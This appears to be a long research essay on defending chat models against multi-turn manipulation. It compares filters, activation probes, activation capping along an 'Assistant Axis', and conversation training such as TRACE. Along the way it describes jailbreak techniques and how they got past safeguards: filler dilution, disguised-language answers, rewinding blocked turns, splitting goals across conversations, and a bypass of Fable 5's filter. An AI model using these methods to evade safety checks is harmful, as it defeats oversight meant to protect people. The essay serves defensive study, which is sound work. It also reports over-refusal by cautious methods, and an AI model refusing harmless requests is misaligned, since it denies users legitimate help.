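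An essay submitted to the online forum LessWrong makes the much stronger claim that maintaining a coherent narrative and checking for safety compete for a finite pool of computation. By this argument, a user who keeps changing roles, moods and relationships would force the model to use more computation on the story, leaving less for safety. LessWrong rejected the essay as LLM-written because it bars first-time writers from submitting AI-written text, so the rejection is not evidence against the argument. But the essay reports no experiment, and its claim fits poorly with how these models compute.

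Current chat models are mostly transformers, networks that process text in small pieces called tokens. Every token passes through the same layers and takes a similar amount of computation whether the conversation is simple or complicated, though comparing it with the earlier text takes more as the conversation grows. Refusal comes out of the same calculation as everything else, so there is no separate safety process that depends on leftover computation. A model that writes out reasoning before it answers may have a limit on the length of that reasoning. In that case a demanding story could leave less room for other reasoning, but the post includes no measurement of this either.

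Attention is the closest thing a transformer has to a finite budget. The model uses it to draw on earlier tokens, and each time it does, the weights on those tokens add up to one. If a warning had fifty times the raw weight of any other token, it would receive half of the attention among 50 other tokens, but only 5% among 950. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports a case where five tokens at the start of the text received 30.1% of the attention, while the instructions, user messages and tool results together received 13.5%.

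Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) provide the best evidence, in *LongGuard*, that this dilution can weaken safety checks. They hid short unsafe passages in harmless encyclopaedia text and tested 15 content filters on the result. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe cases that the filters caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. When they filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, the share fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. In the six filters whose internals they examined, attention to the unsafe passage dropped to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. Boosting that attention in a small part of the network recovered at most 6.4 points.

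These results lend the essay little support. Chen and colleagues studied separate filters, not chat models in dialogue, and their filler was encyclopaedia text with no story to maintain. The loss also varied widely. One filter went from catching 86% of unsafe cases to almost none, while another went from 84% to 69%. That spread would be surprising if transformers had a fixed safety budget. The results are more a reason for caution about having a filter read very long conversations.

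Emura and Sugawara (2026) test competition between tasks more directly in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They mixed sums into sentences and asked seven models about the sentences, telling them either to ignore the sums or to solve them. Having to solve the sums made three models worse at understanding implausible sentences, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender, although two of the three still scored close to 100%. The other four did worse when sums were present, but having to solve them made no clear difference. Two tasks can therefore interfere with each other in some models, but the study didn't involve safety. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) proposes, based on correlations, that difficult reasoning about several images leaves less capacity for safety constraints.

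The budget claim and the evidence account make different predictions about a complicated story that makes the user look more suspicious. The story should weaken refusal if it uses up resources the model needs for safety, but strengthen refusal if the model is weighing evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that extra refusals in the conversation history make later compliance less likely. This favours the evidence account, because those refusals also give the model more text to process, which the budget claim predicts would make compliance more likely.

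## The case that filters reading the whole exchange are enough

A user can spend twenty turns changing how a model interprets a conversation without getting anything dangerous. The harm comes when the model writes dangerous help in a reply. Supporters of filters therefore argue that an exchange classifier can block that reply, whatever path the conversation took, without estimating the model's interpretive state.

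In the notation used earlier, a filter that reads the whole exchange computes a score $s(H_{t-1}, p_t, r_t)$ and blocks the reply $r_t$ if the score passes a threshold. The score doesn't use the state $z_t$. Hu and colleagues' concern about harmless replies that set up an unsafe one matters less if the filter checks every reply, because it will also check the unsafe one.

The approach can also avoid estimating how likely the user is to mean harm, an estimate that an attacker can manipulate. Some help, such as a method for making a chemical weapon in quantity, is so dangerous that a developer will forbid it no matter how low that likelihood is. If the same rule applies to everyone, lying about their job shouldn't help an attacker.

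This argument assumes that at least one reply looks harmful to a reader who has seen the conversation so far. If a user splits a goal into parts within one conversation, the filter can block the reply that would supply the last part, but the user already has the earlier ones. The filter cannot see parts in other conversations, and it has nothing to flag when the harm involves no forbidden content.

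### A second reader of the same transcript

A filter only has to label a conversation, so it has no role to stay in and no earlier answers of its own to keep consistent with, unlike a chat model that has already taken on a role and perhaps made concessions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's input filter in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The filter places the whole input inside a template that explains the classification task, and a language model trained for the task predicts the label.

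How much this separation is worth depends on how often the model and the filter fail together:

$$P(\text{harmful help gets through}) = P(\text{model gives it}) \times P(\text{filter misses it} \mid \text{model gives it})$$

Suppose the model gives harmful help in 10% of attempts. If the filter misses 5% of those replies, 0.5% of attempts succeed. But if the false context that misled the model also misleads the filter on half of those replies, 5% of attempts succeed.

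The main objection to the independence argument is that a user's lie can mislead the filter as well as the model. The filter is usually a language model itself, and it reads the same transcript. It may not be bound by the assistant's earlier concessions, but a false claim at turn 1 is still in its input. A separate filter should therefore help most when the model fails because it is following its own earlier replies, and least when the user has told a convincing lie.

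One early test suggests that the filters and the model's own training don't usually fail on the same attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a set of jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the first filters added, so the filters missed only about 5% of the attacks that the model's training let through. These were automated test attacks, though, and a determined person can keep changing an attack until it gets past both.

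### From two filters to one

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting how often harmless requests were refused.

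A model without refusal training writes requests that cover both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also devises new attacks, some of which run over several turns. This helps with the shortage of multi-turn training data because nobody has to write the conversations by hand. The team then trains the filters on all of this and a pool of ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, a developer changes the lists and generates new data.

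The first generation had two filters, one that read the user's input and one that read only the model's reply. At every token, the output filter used the text so far to predict whether the complete reply would be harmful, so the system could stop a reply partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No tester got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the reply. The prototype refused far too many legitimate requests. A later version raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic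 has since reported one universal jailbreak (a method that works on most questions in a domain) against this generation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the two filters. One scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and the other had the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. The output filter saw the disguised answer without the question, just as a static filter sees "yes, use the same weight" without any information about the nut allergy.

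Disguising an attack can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks is a concern, because attackers could look for disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with a single exchange classifier. It reads the user's message, then checks the reply a batch of tokens at a time as the model writes it, with the conversation as context. They found that the existing input classifier could do this without special training. The change increased the computation the filter needed by about 50%, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

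### Making the filter cheap enough to run on everything

The next version reduced that overhead with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. OpenAI's two-stage system first picks out text on a risky topic, whereas this one looks for jailbreak attempts from the start.

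The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and sent it roughly 10% of traffic. If one run of the large classifier is one unit, the first stage used 0.33 units per exchange and the second averaged 0.10, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. The first stage also needs high sensitivity, because any harmful exchange it misses never reaches the large classifier.

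To make the first look cheaper still, Cunningham and colleagues turned to the guarded model's own internal activity. At every layer and for every token, the model produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The team trained the probe on a smoothed version of that score:

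$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ contains the learned weights and $b$ is a constant. The bracketed part is the raw score for one token. Positive scores count towards "harmful" and negative scores towards "harmless". The formula averages the scores of the last $M$ tokens, and the team used $M = 16$.

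Averaging the token scores gives a single alarming word less effect than a steady run of mildly suspicious ones. Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one, perhaps the name of a poison, scores +20. The average is −2.5, which is still clearly on the harmless side. Sixteen tokens that score only +1 each average +1, which is on the harmful side. In live use the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because that requires storing only one number.

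Training the probe raised a problem that conversation monitors also face. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If two exchanges share the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token's error the weight

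$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight favours the highest scores. Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless get almost no weight, so training hardly penalises it for a low score on an innocent opening. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight.

This training encourages the probe to keep its score low until the text itself looks harmful, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues would have a monitor give early warning by looking for a suspicious framing in the first turn or two. The training suits a filter whose only job is to block forbidden content, and it should avoid flagging many honest users whose conversations only start like an attacker's.

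The team estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

A probe can be more independent of a separate classifier than a second classifier is, even though it reads the activity of the model that the conversation may have misled. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get weapons information. The probe's scores agreed less with the better classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the better classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

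The probe and the two classifiers had learned from similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. Both classifiers read text and can share blind spots even though they are separate programs. But the comparison doesn't settle the original question about independence, because it measures agreement between filters, not how often a filter and the model's trained refusal fail in the same conversations. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did.

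In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, for example, the result is −0.25, so a confident classifier can cancel the probe's alarm.

### What the bounty tests found

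Anthropic paid outside testers to attack all four systems. Each campaign had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Language models graded the answers against lists of expected details.

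| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
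| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. It uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

The comparison rests on 21 vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair of filters, it would be expected to account for 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities testers found in the two systems, because it received about a quarter of the queries. It would still have two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance. The ranking of the newer systems is even less certain. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.

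Pooling the three newer systems makes the case stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If the old and newer systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer ones would appear between 4% and 5% of the time. These calculations treat every query as an independent trial, but one persistent tester can send thousands of related queries, so the true uncertainty is greater. There is moderate evidence that the newer systems are harder to break than the old pair, but hardly any that the three differ from one another in this respect.

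The campaigns also differed in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with grading lists. These changes should have helped the attackers. But Anthropic also stopped deducting queries from a limited credit, and testers who can send queries more freely may find fewer vulnerabilities per query even if the filter is no better. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and finally Sonnet 4.5.

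The zeros for the cascade and the final system both need qualification. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, "no universal jailbreak" means that no attack got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of questions, and the one serious vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight.

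The counts also don't separate long conversations from single messages. They measure how hard it was to get forbidden content past the filter by any route, which is the right test of the general argument, but not whether the filter works as well against gradual persuasion as against a disguised request. The offline comparison of probes and classifiers also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Given the losses that Chen, Wu and Hu measured in long texts, very long conversations should be tested separately.

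The refusal figures are encouraging but need similar care. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, during a month-long shadow deployment on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the filter scored queries without acting on them. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the table's rebuilt version of the older filters refused only 0.073%, and compared with that figure the drop is a little under a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system.

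### When the forbidden content is hard to list

This kind of filter is well suited to weapons of mass destruction, because a developer can write down most of what to forbid and few honest users need it. Cybersecurity is harder. The same analysis of a software flaw can help someone exploit it or fix it, so the filter has to either take the user's explanation into account or block some honest work.

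Anthropic chose to block broadly when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity or most of biology and chemistry, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the user still gets an answer. Even so, the filter clearly covered far more than a short list of weapons questions.

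*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifier deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, which the company calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets just past the classifier then reaches mostly harmless material. The margin protects against the classifier's mistakes, but it also blocks harmless requests from honest users.

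Researchers at Amazon got past the filter and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users until 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same work, and classed the bypass as minor. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

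The biology filter had also been too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Most of the earlier switches must therefore have involved questions Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer, such as how to interpret laboratory results.

In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider cybersecurity margin because the model was more capable in that field, yet it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because Anthropic counted only blocked uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Harmless requests inside the margin don't count as false positives, even though they are blocked. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) still gives the cybersecurity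 and biology safeguards as the reason the company can offer the November model to everyone.

Outside testing of the filters has had mixed results. Fable 5's cybersecurity bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short testing period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that breaking these safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack defeated Constitutional Classifiers, and recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and expects that an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags.

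An exchange classifier can miss such patterns even when it reads the entire transcript. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an attacking program had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever the filter blocked it. Rewinding removes the blocked turn from the transcript, so a filter that works only from the transcript has no record of the blocked attempt. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did, though most of the tasks were simple.

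Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests.

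## The case for making the model itself steadier

Blocking a harmful reply with a filter doesn't change the model that wrote it. The model may well write something similar on the next attempt, or something harmful that the filter misses because it contains no forbidden content. Some researchers therefore think outside checks treat the symptoms, and would rather change the model so that a conversation cannot shift its behavior as far.

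*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what needs fixing. A model first learns to imitate every kind of writer and character. Later training has it play one of them, the helpful assistant, but Lu and colleagues think this "only loosely tethers" the model to the role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a related argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that nobody ever defined the assistant coherently, so the model fills in the character from patterns in its training text.

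If the problem is that the model's behavior shifts too easily, developers can try to steady it while it is running by limiting how far its internal activity can move. They can also try training it beforehand on conversations in which someone tries to manipulate it.

### Locating the assistant

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five instructions to play it, which made 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged how fully each answer kept to the role, and the team dropped roles that the first model had rarely managed to play.

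For each remaining role, they averaged the model's activations over the text of its answers to get a vector, or list of numbers, representing the role. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the directions in which these vectors differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, depending on the model.

The largest direction had almost the same meaning in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. When given no role, each model lay 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the other main directions, it lay somewhere in the middle.

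The team then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, $\bar h_r$ is the average when it fully plays role $r$, and $R$ is the set of roles. A model's position on the axis, called its projection, is a weighted sum of the numbers in its current activation, with the numbers in $v$ as the weights, much like a linear probe's score. A higher projection means the model's activity looks more like its default.

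To test whether the axis influences the model's character or only tracks it, Lu and colleagues also added multiples of $v$ to the activations while the models wrote. Pushing a model away from the assistant made it more likely to take on an identity completely. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character.

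Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the team steered two pretrained-only models along it, the models wrote more often about helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often about spiritual callings. This supports the idea that developers built the assistant from characters the model had learned in pretraining.

### How conversations move the model

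To measure drift, Lu and colleagues used three stronger models to simulate users. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. During coding and writing, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. The pattern was the same for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

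Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the projection high. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular author's voice lowered it.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. The model may therefore be following the user, an explanation that fits the measurements at least as well as the gradual slide from its previous position that the word "drift" suggests.

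This analysis can't rule out an effect of the earlier turns. It pooled all four areas, so a method that could only tell therapy messages from coding messages would have predicted the position fairly well. Messages within one conversation also tend to resemble each other, which leaves little change in position to explain. The counterfactual test is a better check because it keeps the last message and changes the history.

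Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, ran a very similar test on long coding sessions, in which a model uses tools to work through a programming job, sometimes for thousands of steps. The team copied a session at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated personal question, such as which programming language it liked best, then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner.

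After one representative session, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations scored at least 0.30 lower than after the filler. For example, a model that normally denies having a favourite programming language might name Python. Even coding sessions can therefore affect how a model presents itself, although Lu and colleagues found little movement during the coding itself.

However, the change doesn't look much like a process. It was already present at the earliest point measured and did not keep growing. Ding and colleagues also found a similar change after a shuffled session and after a session from an unrelated project, so it came from having real work in the history, whatever its order. The software's summaries of older text, which one might expect to reset the model, made almost no difference across 169 cases.

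The measured size of the effect depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions in the collection, the main judge's scores showed an average loss of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Judges from five model families disagreed about whether the average was a loss or a gain, but they agreed on which models changed more than others.

None of these personal questions had a harmful answer. The best evidence that distance from the assistant makes a model less safe comes from a two-turn experiment by Lu and colleagues. They paired each of 2,750 openings, in which the model played a role and answered a harmless question, with 440 harmful questions. The further the opening had moved the model from the assistant, the more of the harmful questions it answered. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depended on the character.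 An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

If a low projection makes harmful answers more likely, one remedy is to stop it from falling too far. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping, although here it works as a floor:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. If a token's projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and brings the projection up to 10. The part of $h$ perpendicular to the axis does not change.

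Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token, even when no correction is needed. That can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that both the intended effect and the damage can vary sharply with the layer and the steering strength. Capping should do less harm because it acts only below the floor, but someone still has to choose the floor and the layers.

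Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by trying many combinations on Qwen and Llama. For each combination, they measured harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character, and performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best combination capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the floor close to the assistant's average projection. A floor at the average must also adjust a good deal of normal activity, so capping doesn't act only in extreme cases.

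With these settings, harmful answers fell by nearly 60% without any overall loss on the four ability tests. That is impressive for such a simple change, but these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models without capping, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The 60% figure may also slightly overstate the benefit, because the team picked the settings using the same tests that it reports.

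Those jailbreaks assigned the character at the start, so the 60% figure doesn't measure protection against gradual drift. Lu and colleagues examined drift in a few case studies, replaying conversations with capping switched on and the user's messages unchanged. In one, the user began by telling Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's past moved Qwen further from the assistant, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. Without capping, Qwen consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but by the end it refused a question about fake passports in half of the runs. With capping, it kept the role but refused such requests or suggested legal alternatives. Capping also made replies safer in three conversations with emotionally vulnerable or deluded users.

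The broker's case suggests that a developer may not need access to activations to bring a model back, since a few ordinary questions partly did so. Ding and colleagues similarly inserted a short scripted exchange stating that the model was an AI with no preferences of its own. Scores returned almost to the maximum on nearly all the models. Many of the test questions asked about preferences, which makes this recovery less surprising. In a separate test of output format, the scripted exchange worked no better than a placebo exchange that didn't mention the model's character.

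### Training on whole conversations

Capping holds one internal quantity steady regardless of what the user is trying to do. Training on conversations can teach the model to change its behaviour as the evidence changes. In *TRACE*, the method by Miah, Anika and colleagues described earlier, the model scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the user before replying. Another method mentioned earlier has the same name but trains on single requests.

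The team collected 4,000 hostile conversations by running five automated attack methods against models without this training. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 on sensitive but legitimate subjects. For the sensitive ones, they took harmless requests that models often wrongly refuse and wrote up to three earlier turns leading towards each one. The training data therefore also included conversations that became more delicate without becoming dangerous.

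A conversation of eight turns becomes eight training examples, each containing the history up to one user message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each example, recording any signs of manipulation, the scores for both readings, the risk score out of 5 and the action to take. If the action was to decline, the team replaced the original reply with a safe refusal. Otherwise they kept it.

Labelling every turn matters because the right behaviour changes partway through the conversation. If the only label in each hostile conversation were a refusal at the end, the model could learn to refuse whenever a conversation gets long. Labelling all eight turns also trains it to answer the opening messages normally.

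In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce the labels and replies. In the second it writes eight responses to the same example, and training favours those that score better than the group's average:

$$\hat A^{(i)} = \sum_k w_k\left(R_k^{(i)} - \bar R_k\right)$$

$R_k^{(i)}$ is the reward that response $i$ earns on component $k$, $\bar R_k$ is the average of that reward over the eight responses, and $w_k$ is the component's weight. The weights are 50% for a reply that suits the correct action and matches the model's own assessment, 30% for an accurate risk score, and 20% for identifying the correct signs of manipulation.

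The reward for a risk score depends on the size and direction of the error. If the right score is 4, a response that gives 4 earns +1. A score of 5 earns −0.2, a score of 3 earns −0.4, and anything lower earns −1. Underestimating the risk by one point therefore carries twice the penalty of overestimating it by one. To discourage the model from avoiding risk by being unhelpful, the reward for a helpful answer shrinks if the answer is much shorter than the reference.

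All of these rewards depend on a single turn rather than on how the conversation ends, so the model learns to judge the transcript it is given and only indirectly to steer the conversation toward a better outcome. The hostile histories also came from attacks on less protected models, so they may contain few examples of what an attacker tries after this model declines.

The tests of *TRACE* used 120 harmful goals kept out of the training data and seven attack methods, two of them absent from training. The comparison included X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard, which are both trained on hostile conversations, and STAIR, which trains a model to reason about the safety of single requests. It also included the barrier function that Hu and colleagues developed to monitor a conversation from outside. Averaging the published results by whether TRACE had trained on the attack method gives:

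| Defence | Success of the five attacks in TRACE's training | Success of the two other attacks | Harmless sensitive requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 79.0% | 64.6% | 93.0% |
| Hu and colleagues' barrier function | 49.6% | 53.0% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | 50.0% | 30.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.3% | 37.9% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 35.2% | 22.1% | 53.1% |
| *TRACE*, first stage only | 27.8% | 32.1% | 90.1% |
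| *TRACE*, both stages | 12.5% | 19.6% | 93.3% |

The fully trained model resisted attacks far better than the original and answered harmless requests just as often. The second stage produced much of the improvement and raised both safety and helpfulness. The same training method worked slightly better on Qwen3-8B, where average attack success across the seven methods fell from 77.0% to 13.8%, than on Llama, where it fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The added reasoning uses about 250 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 520 under attack.

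### Unfamiliar manipulation and longer conversations

Some of this protection carried over to new kinds of attack. Training cut successful attacks by about 84% for the methods used in training and by about 70% for the two new ones. But *TRACE* beat STAIR by a large margin only on the attacks it had trained on. On the two new ones, it allowed 47 successes in 240 attempts and STAIR allowed 53, a difference that could easily be chance.

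STAIR was not trained on hostile conversations, so general caution seems to protect a model against unfamiliar manipulation about as well as training on such conversations does. But STAIR's caution left nearly half of the harmless sensitive requests without a full answer. Conversation training here mainly added the ability to distinguish manipulative users from those making harmless requests.

Red-Queen-Guard's protection transferred unevenly. It cut one attack method's success rate from 45% to 9%, but another's only from 87% to 80%. Results for Hu and colleagues' barrier function varied even more, so an outside monitor that has learned to recognize dangerous conversations can have the same weakness as a trained model.

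Training on conversations may also help with single messages, as it did in SaFeR-Steer. *MUSE* (2025) reports that its protection extends to single-turn tests. *TRACE* reduced the success rate of a strong single-message attacker, allowed ten attempts per goal, from 91% to 38% on Llama. Those tests had no history to interpret, so the training must also have improved how the model judges requests in general.

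There is much less evidence about long conversations. The published breakdown for *TRACE* runs only to turn 7. By then the model detected signs of manipulation in 85% of hostile conversations and declined in 76%, up from almost none at turn 1. It rarely detected any in ordinary conversations. A model that reasons about a transcript at turn 7 may reason less well at turn 200, especially since Chen, Wu and Hu found that filters performed worse on very long texts.

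The over-refusal scores have a similar gap because they come from single requests. They don't measure how often the model refuses an honest user who has spent twenty turns on a sensitive subject and whose earlier messages include the claims of expertise and hypothetical questions that the model has learned to treat as warning signs.

### The cost to role-play

A novelist who asks for a villain's monologue wants the model to leave its default character. Lu and colleagues found that such requests lower the model's projection on the axis, so a floor on that projection would affect this kind of work. Their ability tests did not include fiction or role-play, so their finding that capping did not reduce performance overall doesn't extend to either.

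Keeping a model near the assistant end of the axis seems likely to limit harmless roles as well as dangerous ones, since the other end is the average of every role the model can play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar measure that runs from the assistant to a set of other characters. On either scale, a floor that makes the model less able to play a demon will also make it less able to play an angel, to about the same degree.

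The damage may still be modest. In the insider-trading case, Qwen kept playing the broker under capping and changed only what the broker was willing to explain, which is roughly how a developer would want a model to handle a villain. But this is one example with one character, and it provides little evidence about the quality of the writing.

Conversation training can draw the distinction more precisely. *TRACE* treats fiction wrapped around a harmful request as a possible sign of manipulation, but it also requires the model to set out the strongest innocent explanation before deciding. The model would ordinarily allow a villain who threatens people but not one who recites working instructions. The developer could also leave capping off in some products, such as a writing tool that has other safeguards.

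### From open models to frontier models

The three models that Lu and colleagues studied have at most 70 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model or wrote out reasoning before answering. Their strongest evidence that the results might apply more widely is that models from three companies organised the characters in nearly the same way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) has since applied capping to tokens that a model writes while reasoning, but it used different directions and aimed to discourage cheating on tasks. Whether capping along an Assistant Axis would protect a reasoning model in conversation remains untested.

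The companies' own reports give more direct evidence for training. OpenAI trains its models against attacks that other models generate, and credits new training techniques for the improved resistance of GPT-6 Astra. To check whether this resistance generalises, it took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks in cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded fell by nearly four-fifths, and *TRACE* reduced attack success on its small models by a similar proportion.

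OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user may intend. Astra did significantly better than its predecessor on every set of these conversations, while refusing fewer harmless requests in general. These results come from the model without its production filters, so the filters cannot explain them. But safety training may not account for all of the improvement, because a more capable model might understand an ambiguous conversation better even with the same training.

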